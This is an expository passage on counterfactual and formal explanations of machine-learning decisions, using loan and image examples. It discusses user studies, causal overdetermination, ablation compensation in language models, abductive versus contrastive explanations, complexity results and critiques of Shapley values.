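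This test would miss the effect of student 5's race, which already had its most favourable value. The provider should therefore also start from a counterfactual on the decision boundary and see whether changing the feature reverses the approval. For student 5, this means setting the exam score to 36.4 and changing race to black. In a linear model, if no value of a feature makes a difference in either test, the feature has no effect for any input. In other models, it could still matter for different inputs, so these tests don't prove that it is irrelevant.

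If the search was exact, the applicant can draw a weaker conclusion with certainty. The nearest counterfactual lies at a distance of 1.6, so every closer input gets a refusal. Changing debt alone by less than 1.6 × 8 = 12.8 therefore cannot be enough, and neither can changing years alone by less than 1.6 × 2 = 3.2. The changes needed are 20 for debt and 4 for years. An applicant would have to know the MADs to calculate these limits, and still could not rule out that a larger change to an unchanged feature would be enough.

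*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A weak counterfactual is a point with a different label, while a strong one also includes a region around the instance where the label stays the same. The paper calls an explanation informative if the recipient can learn something from it about how the model behaves, and proves that strong counterfactuals are informative even for complex models, such as arbitrarily deep decision trees. Weak ones are informative only for simpler classes of models. One such class is trees of limited depth. Another is models whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, provided the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score. If an applicant knew that the lender's score could change by at most 5 points per unit of distance, a counterfactual with a score of 23 would guarantee approval for everything within 0.2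 units of it.

Günther and colleagues want providers to supply this kind of information on an "explanation card". They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative if it has neither a stable region around the counterfactual, where the approval holds, nor one around the instance, where the same changes would work for similar people. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, but says this advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account. The card also says that housing and other credits do not influence the prediction, but that a change of job or in the number of dependants might.

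All of these features except savings are unchanged in the counterfactual, and the card shows which ones matter. An applicant could not have worked this out from the counterfactual alone. On a similar card, the loan applicant would read that region can affect the decision and the weekday cannot. The provider can write such statements only after analysing the model, which is much easier for a small decision tree than for a large neural network.

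### What readers conclude

Few studies have looked at whether people infer that an unchanged feature is irrelevant. The most direct evidence comes from nine interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). The participants had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. They studied an applicant, Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit had received a score of 31 from a neural network with six features. They saw three types of explanation one at a time and answered questions about each using only what it showed.

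All nine participants understood from the counterfactual what Alex could change to score 50. But seven also assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes mattered most to the original score. Four used the direction of a change to infer how the feature's current value had affected the score. For instance, they reasoned that if a feature had to increase, its current value must have lowered the score.

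One participant thought that Alex's number of loans had helped the score, partly because "it is not needed to increase in the smallest changes". This is like inferring that an unchanged feature is irrelevant, except that the participant inferred it was already good. The same reasoning would have been right about student 5's race but wrong about the loan applicant's debt, which lowers the score by 12 points even though the nearest counterfactual leaves it at 30.

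The seven participants' guess about importance had some basis. In a linear model with the MAD-weighted sum, the changed feature is the one with the largest product of weight and spread. That product is a kind of importance measure, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to this person's score.

Larger experiments have asked people to name irrelevant features after seeing counterfactuals for several inputs. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduces a game in which players feed a pack of imaginary aliens for twelve rounds. Each round, players choose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determines how the pack grows. After every second round, one group also sees counterfactuals, which are choices that would have worked better. At the end, players say which plants mattered and which did not. The table shows how many of the five plants they classified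 correctly on average for each question, where guessing would give 2.5.

| Model and group | Which plants mattered | Which plants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Three plants matter, no explanation | 1.90 | 2.42 |
| Three plants matter, counterfactuals | 3.00 | 3.21 |
| Two plants matter, no explanation | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| Two plants matter, counterfactuals | 3.18 | 2.82 |

Counterfactuals helped players with both questions when the model was more complex, but made no significant difference to either when it was simpler. With the simpler model, everyone who saw counterfactuals recognised the plant that made the pack grow faster, compared with 57 per cent of the others, but they were no better at recognising the plants that did nothing. The groups were small, with 39 and 43 players in total.

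In a related experiment with 74 players, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) compared nearest counterfactuals with ones taken from the training data. Players who saw the nearest ones did better than chance at naming the irrelevant plants (3.13 out of five) but not at naming the relevant ones (2.85). Those who saw counterfactuals from the training data beat chance on both questions, though the two groups did not differ significantly.

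These players had better evidence than a refused applicant does. They saw counterfactuals for several of their own choices. A plant that stays the same across varied inputs is more likely to be irrelevant than a feature that stays the same across one applicant's counterfactuals. The players could also test their ideas in the next round, yet they classified only about three plants in five correctly.

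The direction of the counterfactuals also seems to matter. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, used the same game with 161 players and combined the two questions into a score out of ten. Players who saw how they could have done better averaged 6.6, and players who saw how they could have done worse averaged 5.2, close to what guessing would give. The group without explanations scored 6.7, but many of its players answered "I do not know" and were left out of the comparison, so those who remained were probably the more knowledgeable ones.

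People also read too much into the features that do change. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. One group also saw a counterfactual for each of nine factors, some of them absurd. For example, they read that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

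People who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such changes than people who saw only the prediction, but they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals had changed people's beliefs about real-world causes in a way the system's predictions did not justify. The effect was fairly small and did not appear for education and employment sector, which people already considered important.

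In a second experiment, with 271 people, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor linked to higher salaries does not necessarily cause them. Among participants who read the note, those who saw counterfactuals were no longer significantly more willing to recommend the changes than those who saw only the prediction.

A direct statement about what an explanation cannot show may work better than a second explanation. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews, one participant still believed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the important ones, even after reading a separate explanation of feature importance. The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation cannot answer their question and then offers one that can. The chatbot helped participants recognise unsupported conclusions in an online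 study with 316 people, but that study used two other types of explanation, not counterfactuals. A refused applicant would need to be told that a feature missing from every route may still count, and none of these experiments tested such a note.

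## When changing one feature alone has no effect

The obvious way to test whether region matters is to change it and run the model again. In the loan case, this raises the applicant's score from 14 to 17, but the lender still refuses. The lender also refuses when we change only the weekday. If the lender reports only its decisions, the two tests give the same result, even though region affects the score and the weekday doesn't.

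A feature can matter even if changing it alone doesn't change the output. Its effect may be too small to change the output unless another feature also changes (joint influence), or another feature may be enough to keep the output as it is (redundancy).

### Joint influence

Region affects the decision once another feature changes too. The table shows the value each of the other features would need for approval if the rest of the application stayed the same.

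| Feature changed | Needed in region 0 | Needed in region 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 56 | 50 |
| Years in job | 7 | 5.5 |
| Debt | 10 | 17.5 |

If the lender had reported scores as well as decisions, one test would have shown that region matters. Asking for the score is therefore an easy improvement, but it does not always help. Suppose another lender calculates no score and approves only people who have both a permanent job and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't). For an applicant with neither, adding just one of them has no measurable effect.

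### Redundancy

Now suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor.

| High income | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approved |
| No | Yes | Approved |
| Yes | No | Approved |
| No | No | Refused |

If either a high enough income or a guarantor is sufficient for approval, an applicant with both would still be approved after losing one of them. Someone who tested the two features separately would conclude that neither mattered, leaving the approval unexplained. An applicant who is told that the guarantor made no difference might let the guarantor go, and then be refused at the next review because their income has since fallen.

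Redundancy can also occur with a score, as in the earlier example with an income of 56 and seven years in the job.

### Overdetermination and Lewis's test

Philosophers say that an effect is overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of several assassins shooting a victim at the same time.

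Such cases are awkward for the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Lewis made this idea precise in *Causation* (1973). If two events both happened, the second causally depends on the first if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two assassins each fire a fatal shot. If only one had held fire, the victim would still have died, so the death depends on neither shot. The single-feature tests of the guarantor rule give the same result.

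Lewis held that a chain of dependences is enough for causation, even without direct dependence, and this solves a similar puzzle. Suppose that assassins A and B both take aim, but B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, because B would otherwise have fired. But the bullet in mid-air depends on A, and the death depends on the bullet, because B has given up by then. No such chain leads from B to the death. B's action is a preempted cause, one that would have produced the effect if another had not done so first. Looking for a chain does not help when both assassins fire at once. Lewis set these cases aside as "useless as test cases" because he had no firm opinion about them.

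A lender's program could work either way. If it checks income first and looks for a guarantor only when income is low, a high earner's guarantor is like assassin B. If it always checks both, the approval is overdetermined. Both programs produce the table above, so nobody could tell from the decisions alone which one the lender uses.

Philosophers also disagree about whether overdetermining factors are causes individually or only together. Lewis's simple test implies that they are causes only together. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each is a cause because each does what we expect a cause to do. If two vandals throw rocks at a window at once, knowing about one rock is enough to predict that the window will break and to explain why it did. Neither vandal could escape blame by pointing to the other. Louis Loeb had argued against this view that it is unclear whether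 either of two simultaneous assassins killed the victim. Schaffer replies that an unclear verdict is compatible with both views. The argument from prediction applies well to the guarantor rule, since anyone who knows that an applicant has a guarantor can predict the approval.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that keeps the counterfactual test but first allows other factors to take chosen values. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the original version from 2001, an update from 2005 and a newer, stricter one. Under the 2005 version, the test of whether high income caused the approval goes as follows:

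1. The applicant must actually have a high income and an approval. This is true.
2. There must be some setting of the other factors in which removing the high income changes the decision. Set the guarantor to "no". Without the high income, the lender now refuses.
3. With the high income restored, the lender must approve, both when the guarantor stays at "no" and when it returns to its actual value, "yes". It does.
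4. The proposed cause must contain nothing superfluous. It consists of a single factor, so this holds too.

High income is therefore a cause of the approval, and so is the guarantor, by the same reasoning. The weekday would fail at step 2 because it makes no difference under any setting of the other factors. In the loan case, region passes because, with income set to 50, the lender refuses the loan in region 0 and approves it in region 1. Living in region 0 is therefore a cause of the refusal.

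The main objection is that step 2 permits too many settings, including ones that have nothing to do with what happened. In an example that Halpern discusses, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote, and the intended victim survives. The 2001 and 2005 versions imply that the antidote caused the survival, since it would have made the difference if there had been poison, but most people would deny this. The same versions also imply that when a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted against the winner are not causes of the victory, but that, oddly, they become causes if a third candidate stands and gets no votes.

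Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, accepted that the definition had a serious defect and repaired it by adding information about what is normal. A setting then does not count if it is less normal than what actually happened. The 2015 version makes a simpler change by allowing the other factors to be held only at their actual values. Since there was no poison, the antidote alone is no longer a cause.

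A drawback of this reply is that neither factor in the guarantor rule is now a cause on its own. The guarantor can be held only at "yes", and removing the high income then changes nothing. The two factors together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern considers this acceptable because parts of causes play much the same role in the new version as causes did in the old ones. In the loan case, however, region is not even part of a cause. Changing region and income together would reverse the refusal, but changing income alone would too, so region is superfluous. The same is true when region is paired with years in the job or with debt.

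The antidote example seems less troubling when the question is whether a model uses a feature. Whether the antidote saved the victim is a question about one event, but a person who suspects a lender of using region also cares about other applicants, some of whom will have an income of 50. The older versions give the more useful answer for this purpose.

Andreas and Guenther (2022) object more broadly that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to solve overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results for other cases, such as switches. In Halpern's example of a switch, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks meet again further on. Whether flipping the switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival depends on the version of the definition and on the variables chosen to describe the scene. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that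 a definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

### Pictures with several sufficient regions

Redundancy is common in image classification. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) looked for small regions of a picture that are enough to produce its label when a plain colour covers everything else.

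The program MULTEX first estimates how responsible each pixel is for the label, using a measure based on the Halpern–Pearl definition. A factor's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause that contains it. Under the guarantor rule and the 2015 version of the definition, high income and the guarantor each have a responsibility of 1/2. If owning a house were also enough for approval and the applicant owned one, each of the three factors would have a responsibility of 1/3. MULTEX then uncovers a small circle of the picture and enlarges it or moves it towards pixels with high responsibility until the classifier gives the original label. It then removes the pixels that aren't needed for that label. Repeating this from different starting points can produce several regions.

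The classifier ResNet50 recognised a tennis racket in a photograph of a tennis player. Two of the regions that MULTEX found contained part of the racket. A third showed part of the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident about this region (0.25) than about the other two (about 0.23). A tool that returned only one region might well have shown the racket, and a person checking the classifier would then have seen nothing wrong.

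Chockler and colleagues ran the program on 3,923 pictures from the standard ImageNet collection and asked for up to ten non-overlapping regions in each. Only 333 pictures, or 8 per cent, had just one region. When each region also had to reach at least 90 per cent of the classifier's confidence in the whole picture, 52 per cent had just one. How often redundancy appears therefore depends heavily on how strong the evidence in each region has to be. The counts don't show how often the label would stay the same if only one region were covered, because a classifier may respond differently to a nearly complete picture than to an isolated patch.

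### Compensation inside language models

Researchers run a similar test, called ablation, on the internal parts of language models. They disable one component, or replace its output with something uninformative, and measure how much the model's answer changes. A small change might suggest that the component does little.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that ablating one part of a model can understate that part's contribution, because other parts compensate. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters factual prompts, such as one about the sport a certain baseball player played, and ablated its attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, one at a time. For most prompts and layers, the ablation lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed to it, even though later layers also lost some of their input. In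 the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and some other layers that normally reduce the score of the leading answer reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so practice with missing parts cannot explain the compensation.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects such findings with the philosophy of causation. A backup that becomes active only when another component fails is a preempted cause, like assassin B, and ablating components one at a time will miss it. Mueller argues that missing a few causes could matter even in a network with so many components, because models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, so the gaps in the results would not be random. Mueller also admits that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination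 in a large language model. Usually the effects of several components add up, and each effect is measurable.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when several components are disabled together in GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers have mapped in detail. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Three attention heads, which are subunits of attention layers, help produce the name. The model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Disabling these three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

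Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. The guarantor rule has the same problem. For an applicant with a high income, neither removing the guarantor nor changing the weekday has any effect.

They solve this by measuring each candidate's effect twice, once with the main components working and once with them disabled, and ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. Removing the guarantor changes nothing while the high income is present but leads to a refusal when it is missing, whereas changing the weekday has no effect in either case. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above another candidate head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best measure that used only the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing. But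 when the researchers disabled other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. The method therefore depends on knowing which components to disable.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for an ablated component were already working against it, rather than switching on as backups. Removing the component only ends this opposition. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score for an answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. If someone disables the component, the counterweight stops subtracting, and the score falls from 1 to 0. The ablation shows a loss of 1, although the component contributed 3.

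To test this, they gradually varied the strength of the main signal in four language models judging statements true or false. A part that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change in the signal. Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested followed this pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these parts, though it covers only two tasks and signal strengths within the normal range.

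In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found opposition in models that nobody had interfered with. In five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the layer just before them added. The correction gets stronger when the earlier layer contributes more. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism cannot explain the compensation that Gong and colleagues found in that model.

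### Changing several things together

Testing combinations can reveal effects that don't appear when features are changed one at a time. In three of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, two units together carried most of the signal. Changing both affected more of the other parts than changing either one alone, and for small changes the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

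The difficulty is the number of combinations. With 23 features that can each be changed or left alone, there are 23 single changes and 253 pairs, but more than 8 million combinations in all. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which keeps the most effective change and then looks for the best one to add.

Mueller also recommends tests that activate inactive components as well as tests that disable active ones. Under the guarantor rule, adding either a high income or a guarantor brings approval for someone who has neither, so two tests find both factors that the removals missed. For the lender that requires both a permanent job and a guarantor, the tester can start from an applicant who has both and remove one requirement at a time.

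Under other rules, changing one feature can have no effect whichever label the input starts with. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that checks whether at least half of a picture's pixels are green. If the picture has ten pixels, all green, recolouring any five leaves the label unchanged. If none are green, turning any four green doesn't change it either. If the picture also had a border that the classifier ignores, a greedy search that used only the labels would at first find no difference between the border and the pixels that count.

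## What would prove a feature irrelevant

One input where changing a feature changes the output is enough to prove that the model uses the feature. Proving irrelevance is harder, because it requires ruling out every such input, or at least every one that bears on the case. The number of inputs to rule out depends on which of four claims "irrelevant" stands for. The table shows which of these claims hold in the loan case.

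| Claim about a feature | Region | Weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it alone cannot change this applicant's decision | True | True |
| It occurs in no contrastive explanation of this decision | True | True |
| It never affects anyone's decision | False | True |
| It never affects anyone's score | False | True |

Each claim implies the ones above it but not the ones below. Under the earlier rule that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, an applicant with both would still be approved without the guarantor. But the guarantor is still part of a contrastive explanation, because the applicant would be refused without both. A feature can also affect scores without ever affecting a decision. Suppose a lender awards whole points for everything except an extra half-point for applying online, and approves scores of 22 or more. The half-point can raise a score from 21 to 21.5, but it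 can never raise a score below 22 to 22 or more.

### Guaranteeing an output and changing it

The claim about contrastive explanations needs exact definitions. Write v for the instance and κ(x) for the model's output on an input x. A set X of features guarantees the output if

κ(x) = κ(v) for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X

An abductive explanation is a set that guarantees the output and would stop doing so if it lost any of its features. A set Y of features can change the output if

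κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for some x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y

A contrastive explanation is a set that can change the output and could no longer do so if it lost any of its features.

Both definitions cover all possible inputs, so the range of each feature matters. In the loan case, let income run from 0 to 200, years in the job from 0 to 40 and debt from 0 to 100. The three single-feature routes all lie within these ranges, so {income}, {years} and {debt} are contrastive explanations. There are no others, because any larger set that includes one of these contains unnecessary features, and changing region and weekday together only raises the score to 17.

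The only abductive explanation is {income, years, debt}. With these three features at their present values, the score is 14 or 17 whatever the region and weekday, so the lender refuses. Changing any one of the three alone could bring approval.

Region and the weekday are therefore both formally irrelevant to this refusal, but only the weekday is unused. As shown earlier, an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 50 would get the loan only in region 1. Region does not appear in the first applicant's explanations because a large enough rise in income always makes a change of region unnecessary.

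Narrower ranges can make region relevant, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the lender considers only what the applicant could achieve in two years, which is an income of up to 50, up to five years in the job and a debt of no less than 20. Income can then add at most 5 points, years in the job 4 and debt 4, while changing region adds 3. The applicant needs 8 more points, so no single change is enough, and the contrastive explanations are {income, years}, {income, debt}, {income, region} and {years, debt}. Region is now relevant because it appears in one of them. If the income limit were 49 instead of 50, region would be irrelevant again.

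Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, acknowledges a related criticism, that formal explanations cover unrealistic inputs. One remedy is to infer constraints on the inputs and compute the explanations within them. As the example shows, a small difference in these constraints can change whether a feature counts as relevant, so any claim that a feature is formally irrelevant should include the input ranges used.

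### Why both kinds of explanation involve the same features

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped without breaking this condition. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the abductive explanations of an output are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

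With the two-year limits, the abductive explanations are {income, years}, {income, debt} and {years, debt, region}. Each shares at least one feature with each of the four contrastive explanations.

The proof rests on one observation. A set X guarantees the output exactly when the features outside X cannot change it. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Suppose X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then all of Y lies outside X, so the features outside X can change the output, and X does not guarantee it.
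2. Suppose instead that X does not guarantee the output. Then the features outside X can change it. Drop features from this outside set until no more can go. What remains is a contrastive explanation that shares nothing with X.
3. The sets that guarantee the output are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations.

The same argument works with the two kinds swapped. Ignatiev and colleagues give a shorter argument by translating the problem into sets of contradictory logical statements. Raymond Reiter had already established the same relationship for such sets in his work on diagnosis in the 1980s.

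A feature therefore occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. For example, region occurs in the abductive explanation {years, debt, region}. Without region, this set no longer guarantees the refusal, so some contrastive explanation shares no feature with {years, debt}. That contrastive explanation must share a feature with the full set, so it must contain region. Here it is {income, region}. To prove that a feature is formally irrelevant, it is therefore enough to check every explanation of one kind.

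### A complete list and a sample

A complete list of contrastive explanations shows which features are formally relevant. A feature missing from a sample of counterfactuals may still be relevant, because it may belong to a set of changes that the search didn't test.

Samples can also make a feature look formally relevant when it is not. The counterfactual with region 1 and an income of 50 needs both changes, which proves that the model uses region. But it does not make region formally relevant, because a larger change in income alone would be enough. Turning a counterfactual into a contrastive explanation requires checking whether changing fewer features would be enough at any values, not just the values shown.

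*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves two connections between counterfactuals and relevance for features with discrete values, such as categories. A counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features never changes a formally irrelevant one. Also, every relevant feature is changed in at least one counterfactual whose set of changed features cannot be reduced.

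Researchers usually list all the explanations by adapting an algorithm called MARCO. The algorithm picks an unclassified set of features and tests whether fixing their values guarantees the output. If so, it removes features from the set until an abductive explanation remains. If not, changing the features outside the set can change the output, and the algorithm reduces those features to a contrastive explanation. It then excludes every set whose classification follows from the result, and stops when no unclassified sets are left.

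Judging by eye whether a feature is irrelevant is risky even with a tiny model. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The person skips long items, reads short items that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short item that starts a new thread by a known author, they list "short" and "new thread" as the only abductive explanation. But "short" and "known author" also guarantee that the person reads it. Whether the author is known is therefore relevant, even though the tree never checks it on the way to this prediction.

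### How hard the proof is

According to Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, some of these claims are much easier to check than others. They call a feature necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation, and prove that this happens exactly when changing the feature alone can change the output. One can therefore check necessity by running the model once for each alternative value of the feature. This works even for a neural network, if the feature has few values.

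In one example, a decision tree recommends a film. The abductive explanations are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}, so duration is necessary, while rating and year are relevant but not necessary. Whether the film is historical is irrelevant to this recommendation because that feature appears in neither explanation.

For decision trees, formal relevance is also quick to determine. For each leaf with a different output, an algorithm lists the features on which the instance departs from the path to that leaf. It then deletes every list that contains another list. The features in the remaining lists are relevant. The running time grows with the number of features times the square of the number of nodes.

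Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the output for at least one possible input. Region is useful because changing it alone changes the output for the applicant with an income of 50. Usefulness is a property of the whole model, and they prove that a feature is useful exactly when it is relevant to some input's output, or equivalently, necessary to some input's output. Proving that a feature is not useful requires showing that the model gives the same outputs whichever value the feature is fixed at, which is essentially the problem of deciding whether two models are equivalent.

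The table compares decision trees with binary decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can merge. In a free diagram, no path tests a feature twice. In an ordered one, every path also tests the features in the same order. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Model | Necessary for this output? | Relevant to this output? | Useful to the model? |
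|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Ordered binary decision diagram | Fast | Open in 2025 | Fast |
| Free binary decision diagram | Fast | NP-complete | Open in 2025 |

For logical formulas of the form "A and B, or C and D", it is still easy to check whether a feature is necessary. But proving that a feature is not useful is coNP-complete, so, as with NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The paper applies this label to proving that a feature is useful, but its own argument gives the version stated here. Even for decision trees with only yes-or-no features, nobody knows a method that is always fast at counting the abductive explanations that contain a given feature.

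The task can be more feasible than worst-case results suggest. Marques-Silva points out that modern logic solvers can often solve problems that are hard in theory, and that they can explain random forests, even though finding just one explanation is hard in the worst case. Medium-sized and large neural networks have remained a challenge since 2019. Recent methods make more progress on them by guaranteeing the output only for inputs within a set distance of the instance, so a feature that is irrelevant within that distance may still matter for inputs farther away.

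Capdevielle and Cifuentes also score a feature's usefulness by counting the possible inputs for which it is necessary. In the loan case, region's score would be the number of possible applicants who have at least 19 but less than 22 points before any are added for region. They calculated the score for decision trees trained on data about Californian house prices, bicycle rentals and incomes, after dividing numerical features into between three and six bands. With six bands, an average of 2.7 to 3 of the three highest-ranked features were also in SHAP's top three. But on the income data, SHAP always ranked family relationship first, while the usefulness score always ranked capital gains first.

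These experiments test rankings, not proofs of irrelevance. Race ranked near the bottom on the income data, but its low score still means that race decides the output for some inputs. The score also gives every combination of values the same weight, however unlikely, and depends on how the features are divided into bands. With three bands, average occupancy ranked second for house prices, probably because the bands were too coarse to identify wealthy locations.

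### A stricter sense of "necessary"

Amgoud and Cooper define "necessary" more strictly. Their local necessary reason is a part of the instance whose replacement changes the output whatever the new values are. Income is necessary to the loan refusal in Capdevielle and Cifuentes's sense, because some other income would bring approval, but it is not a local necessary reason, because an income of 41 would still lead to refusal. The applicant has no local necessary reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can return one for every possible instance and model.

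One objection to contrastive explanations that only name features is that they are "of no use to a human user", because the user learns that some change to those features would alter the outcome but not which change. This is a fair objection if the user wants advice, but someone who wants to know whether a feature is irrelevant mainly needs to know whether any such change exists.

The other main form in their framework is the sufficient reason, a set of values whose presence would change the output. Ordinary counterfactuals are local sufficient reasons. A global sufficient reason rules out a given output for everyone. If debt cannot exceed 100, an income of 124 is a global sufficient reason against refusal, because even someone with a debt of 100 and no time in the job would score 22. A lender could truthfully say that region makes no difference to anyone who earns at least 124. Such limited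 statements may be more informative than a verdict on one applicant, but they are harder to verify. For a model written as a logical formula, checking an ordinary counterfactual takes one run of the model, but checking a global sufficient reason is coNP-complete.

### Tests that fall short of proof

When a proof isn't available, the simplest test is to try every value of the feature while keeping the rest of the input fixed. If the feature has only a few possible values, this establishes whether it can change the decision by itself. If the feature is numerical and the model's workings are hidden, the tester has to choose which values to try and might miss a narrow range that changes the decision. With a decision tree, one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is enough.

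Repeating the test on other inputs gives evidence about the whole model. If no value of the feature changes the decision for any of 3,000 randomly drawn applicants, one can be 95 per cent confident that the feature matters for fewer than about one applicant in 1,000. Those few applicants could still include everyone in some small group.

Marques-Silva extends the formal definitions to scores and other numerical outputs by counting the output as changed only if it moves by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0, {region} becomes a contrastive explanation of the applicant's loan score of 14, and the weekday is the only irrelevant feature. Raising the threshold to 3 points makes region formally irrelevant again.

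Another option is a semifactual, or "even if" explanation, which describes a change that leaves the output the same. "Even if you had lived in region 1, we would have refused the loan" is true. So are "even if you had applied on a Thursday" and "even if your debt had been 11". A debt of 11 gives a score of 21.6, so a slightly larger change in debt could have brought approval. Each semifactual is correct about one altered input, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the feature doesn't matter.

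A feature's status can also change as more information comes in. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) studies models that predict before all the features are known. Suppose a lender wants to predict whether someone is reliable. A past illness may be uninformative until the lender learns of some late payments, which the illness, rather than unreliability, could explain. Changing the illness feature may then change the prediction. Galwaduge and Samarabandu therefore treat a semifactual feature as a hint about which information to collect next.

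The term "alterfactual" is reserved for features that are irrelevant whatever else is known. This irrelevance is defined by the statistical relationships in the data, on the assumption that the model follows them. But a model may have learned a chance pattern and use a feature unrelated to the outcome. Showing that the weekday is unrelated to repayment, for example, would not prove that a lender's model ignores it.

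Necessity and sufficiency scores replace "some" and "every" with probabilities. Let y be the present output, S a set of features, and x′ values drawn at random. The scores are

necessity: α(S) = P[f(x′ on S, x elsewhere) ≠ y]

sufficiency: β(S) = P[f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) = y]

A necessity score of zero for a single feature means random changes to it alone never change the output. A sufficiency score of 1 means the features in the set S guarantee the output, except for inputs that have no chance of being drawn.

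In the loan case, suppose the random incomes come from the five applicants used earlier to explain the MAD, who earn 25, 30, 40, 50 and 90. Only an income of 90 would bring approval, so income has a necessity score of 0.2. Region alone scores zero. Now suppose a quarter of applicants live in region 1 and region is drawn independently of income. An income of 50 would also bring approval in region 1, so income and region together score 0.25. Adding the weekday to income would leave the score at 0.2. Comparing sets in this way reveals an influence of region that formal relevance misses, though the result depends on where the random values come from.

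### Do Shapley values rank irrelevant features too high?

The attribution method SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts with the model's average output over all inputs, then fixes the features one by one at the instance's values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the average output when that feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders of fixing the features.

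A group of researchers in formal explanation argues that Shapley scores can mislead people by ranking irrelevant features above relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) first made this claim, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such rankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no features.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a counterexample with four such features. In lending terms, a bank approves only people who have no past bankruptcy and hold exactly one of three accounts. It refuses an applicant who has no bankruptcy and no accounts, but would approve them if they opened any one account. The contrastive explanations are therefore the three single accounts, and the only abductive explanation is all three together, as with income, years and debt in the loan case. Bankruptcy is formally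 irrelevant because the bank refuses an applicant with no accounts whether or not they have been bankrupt.

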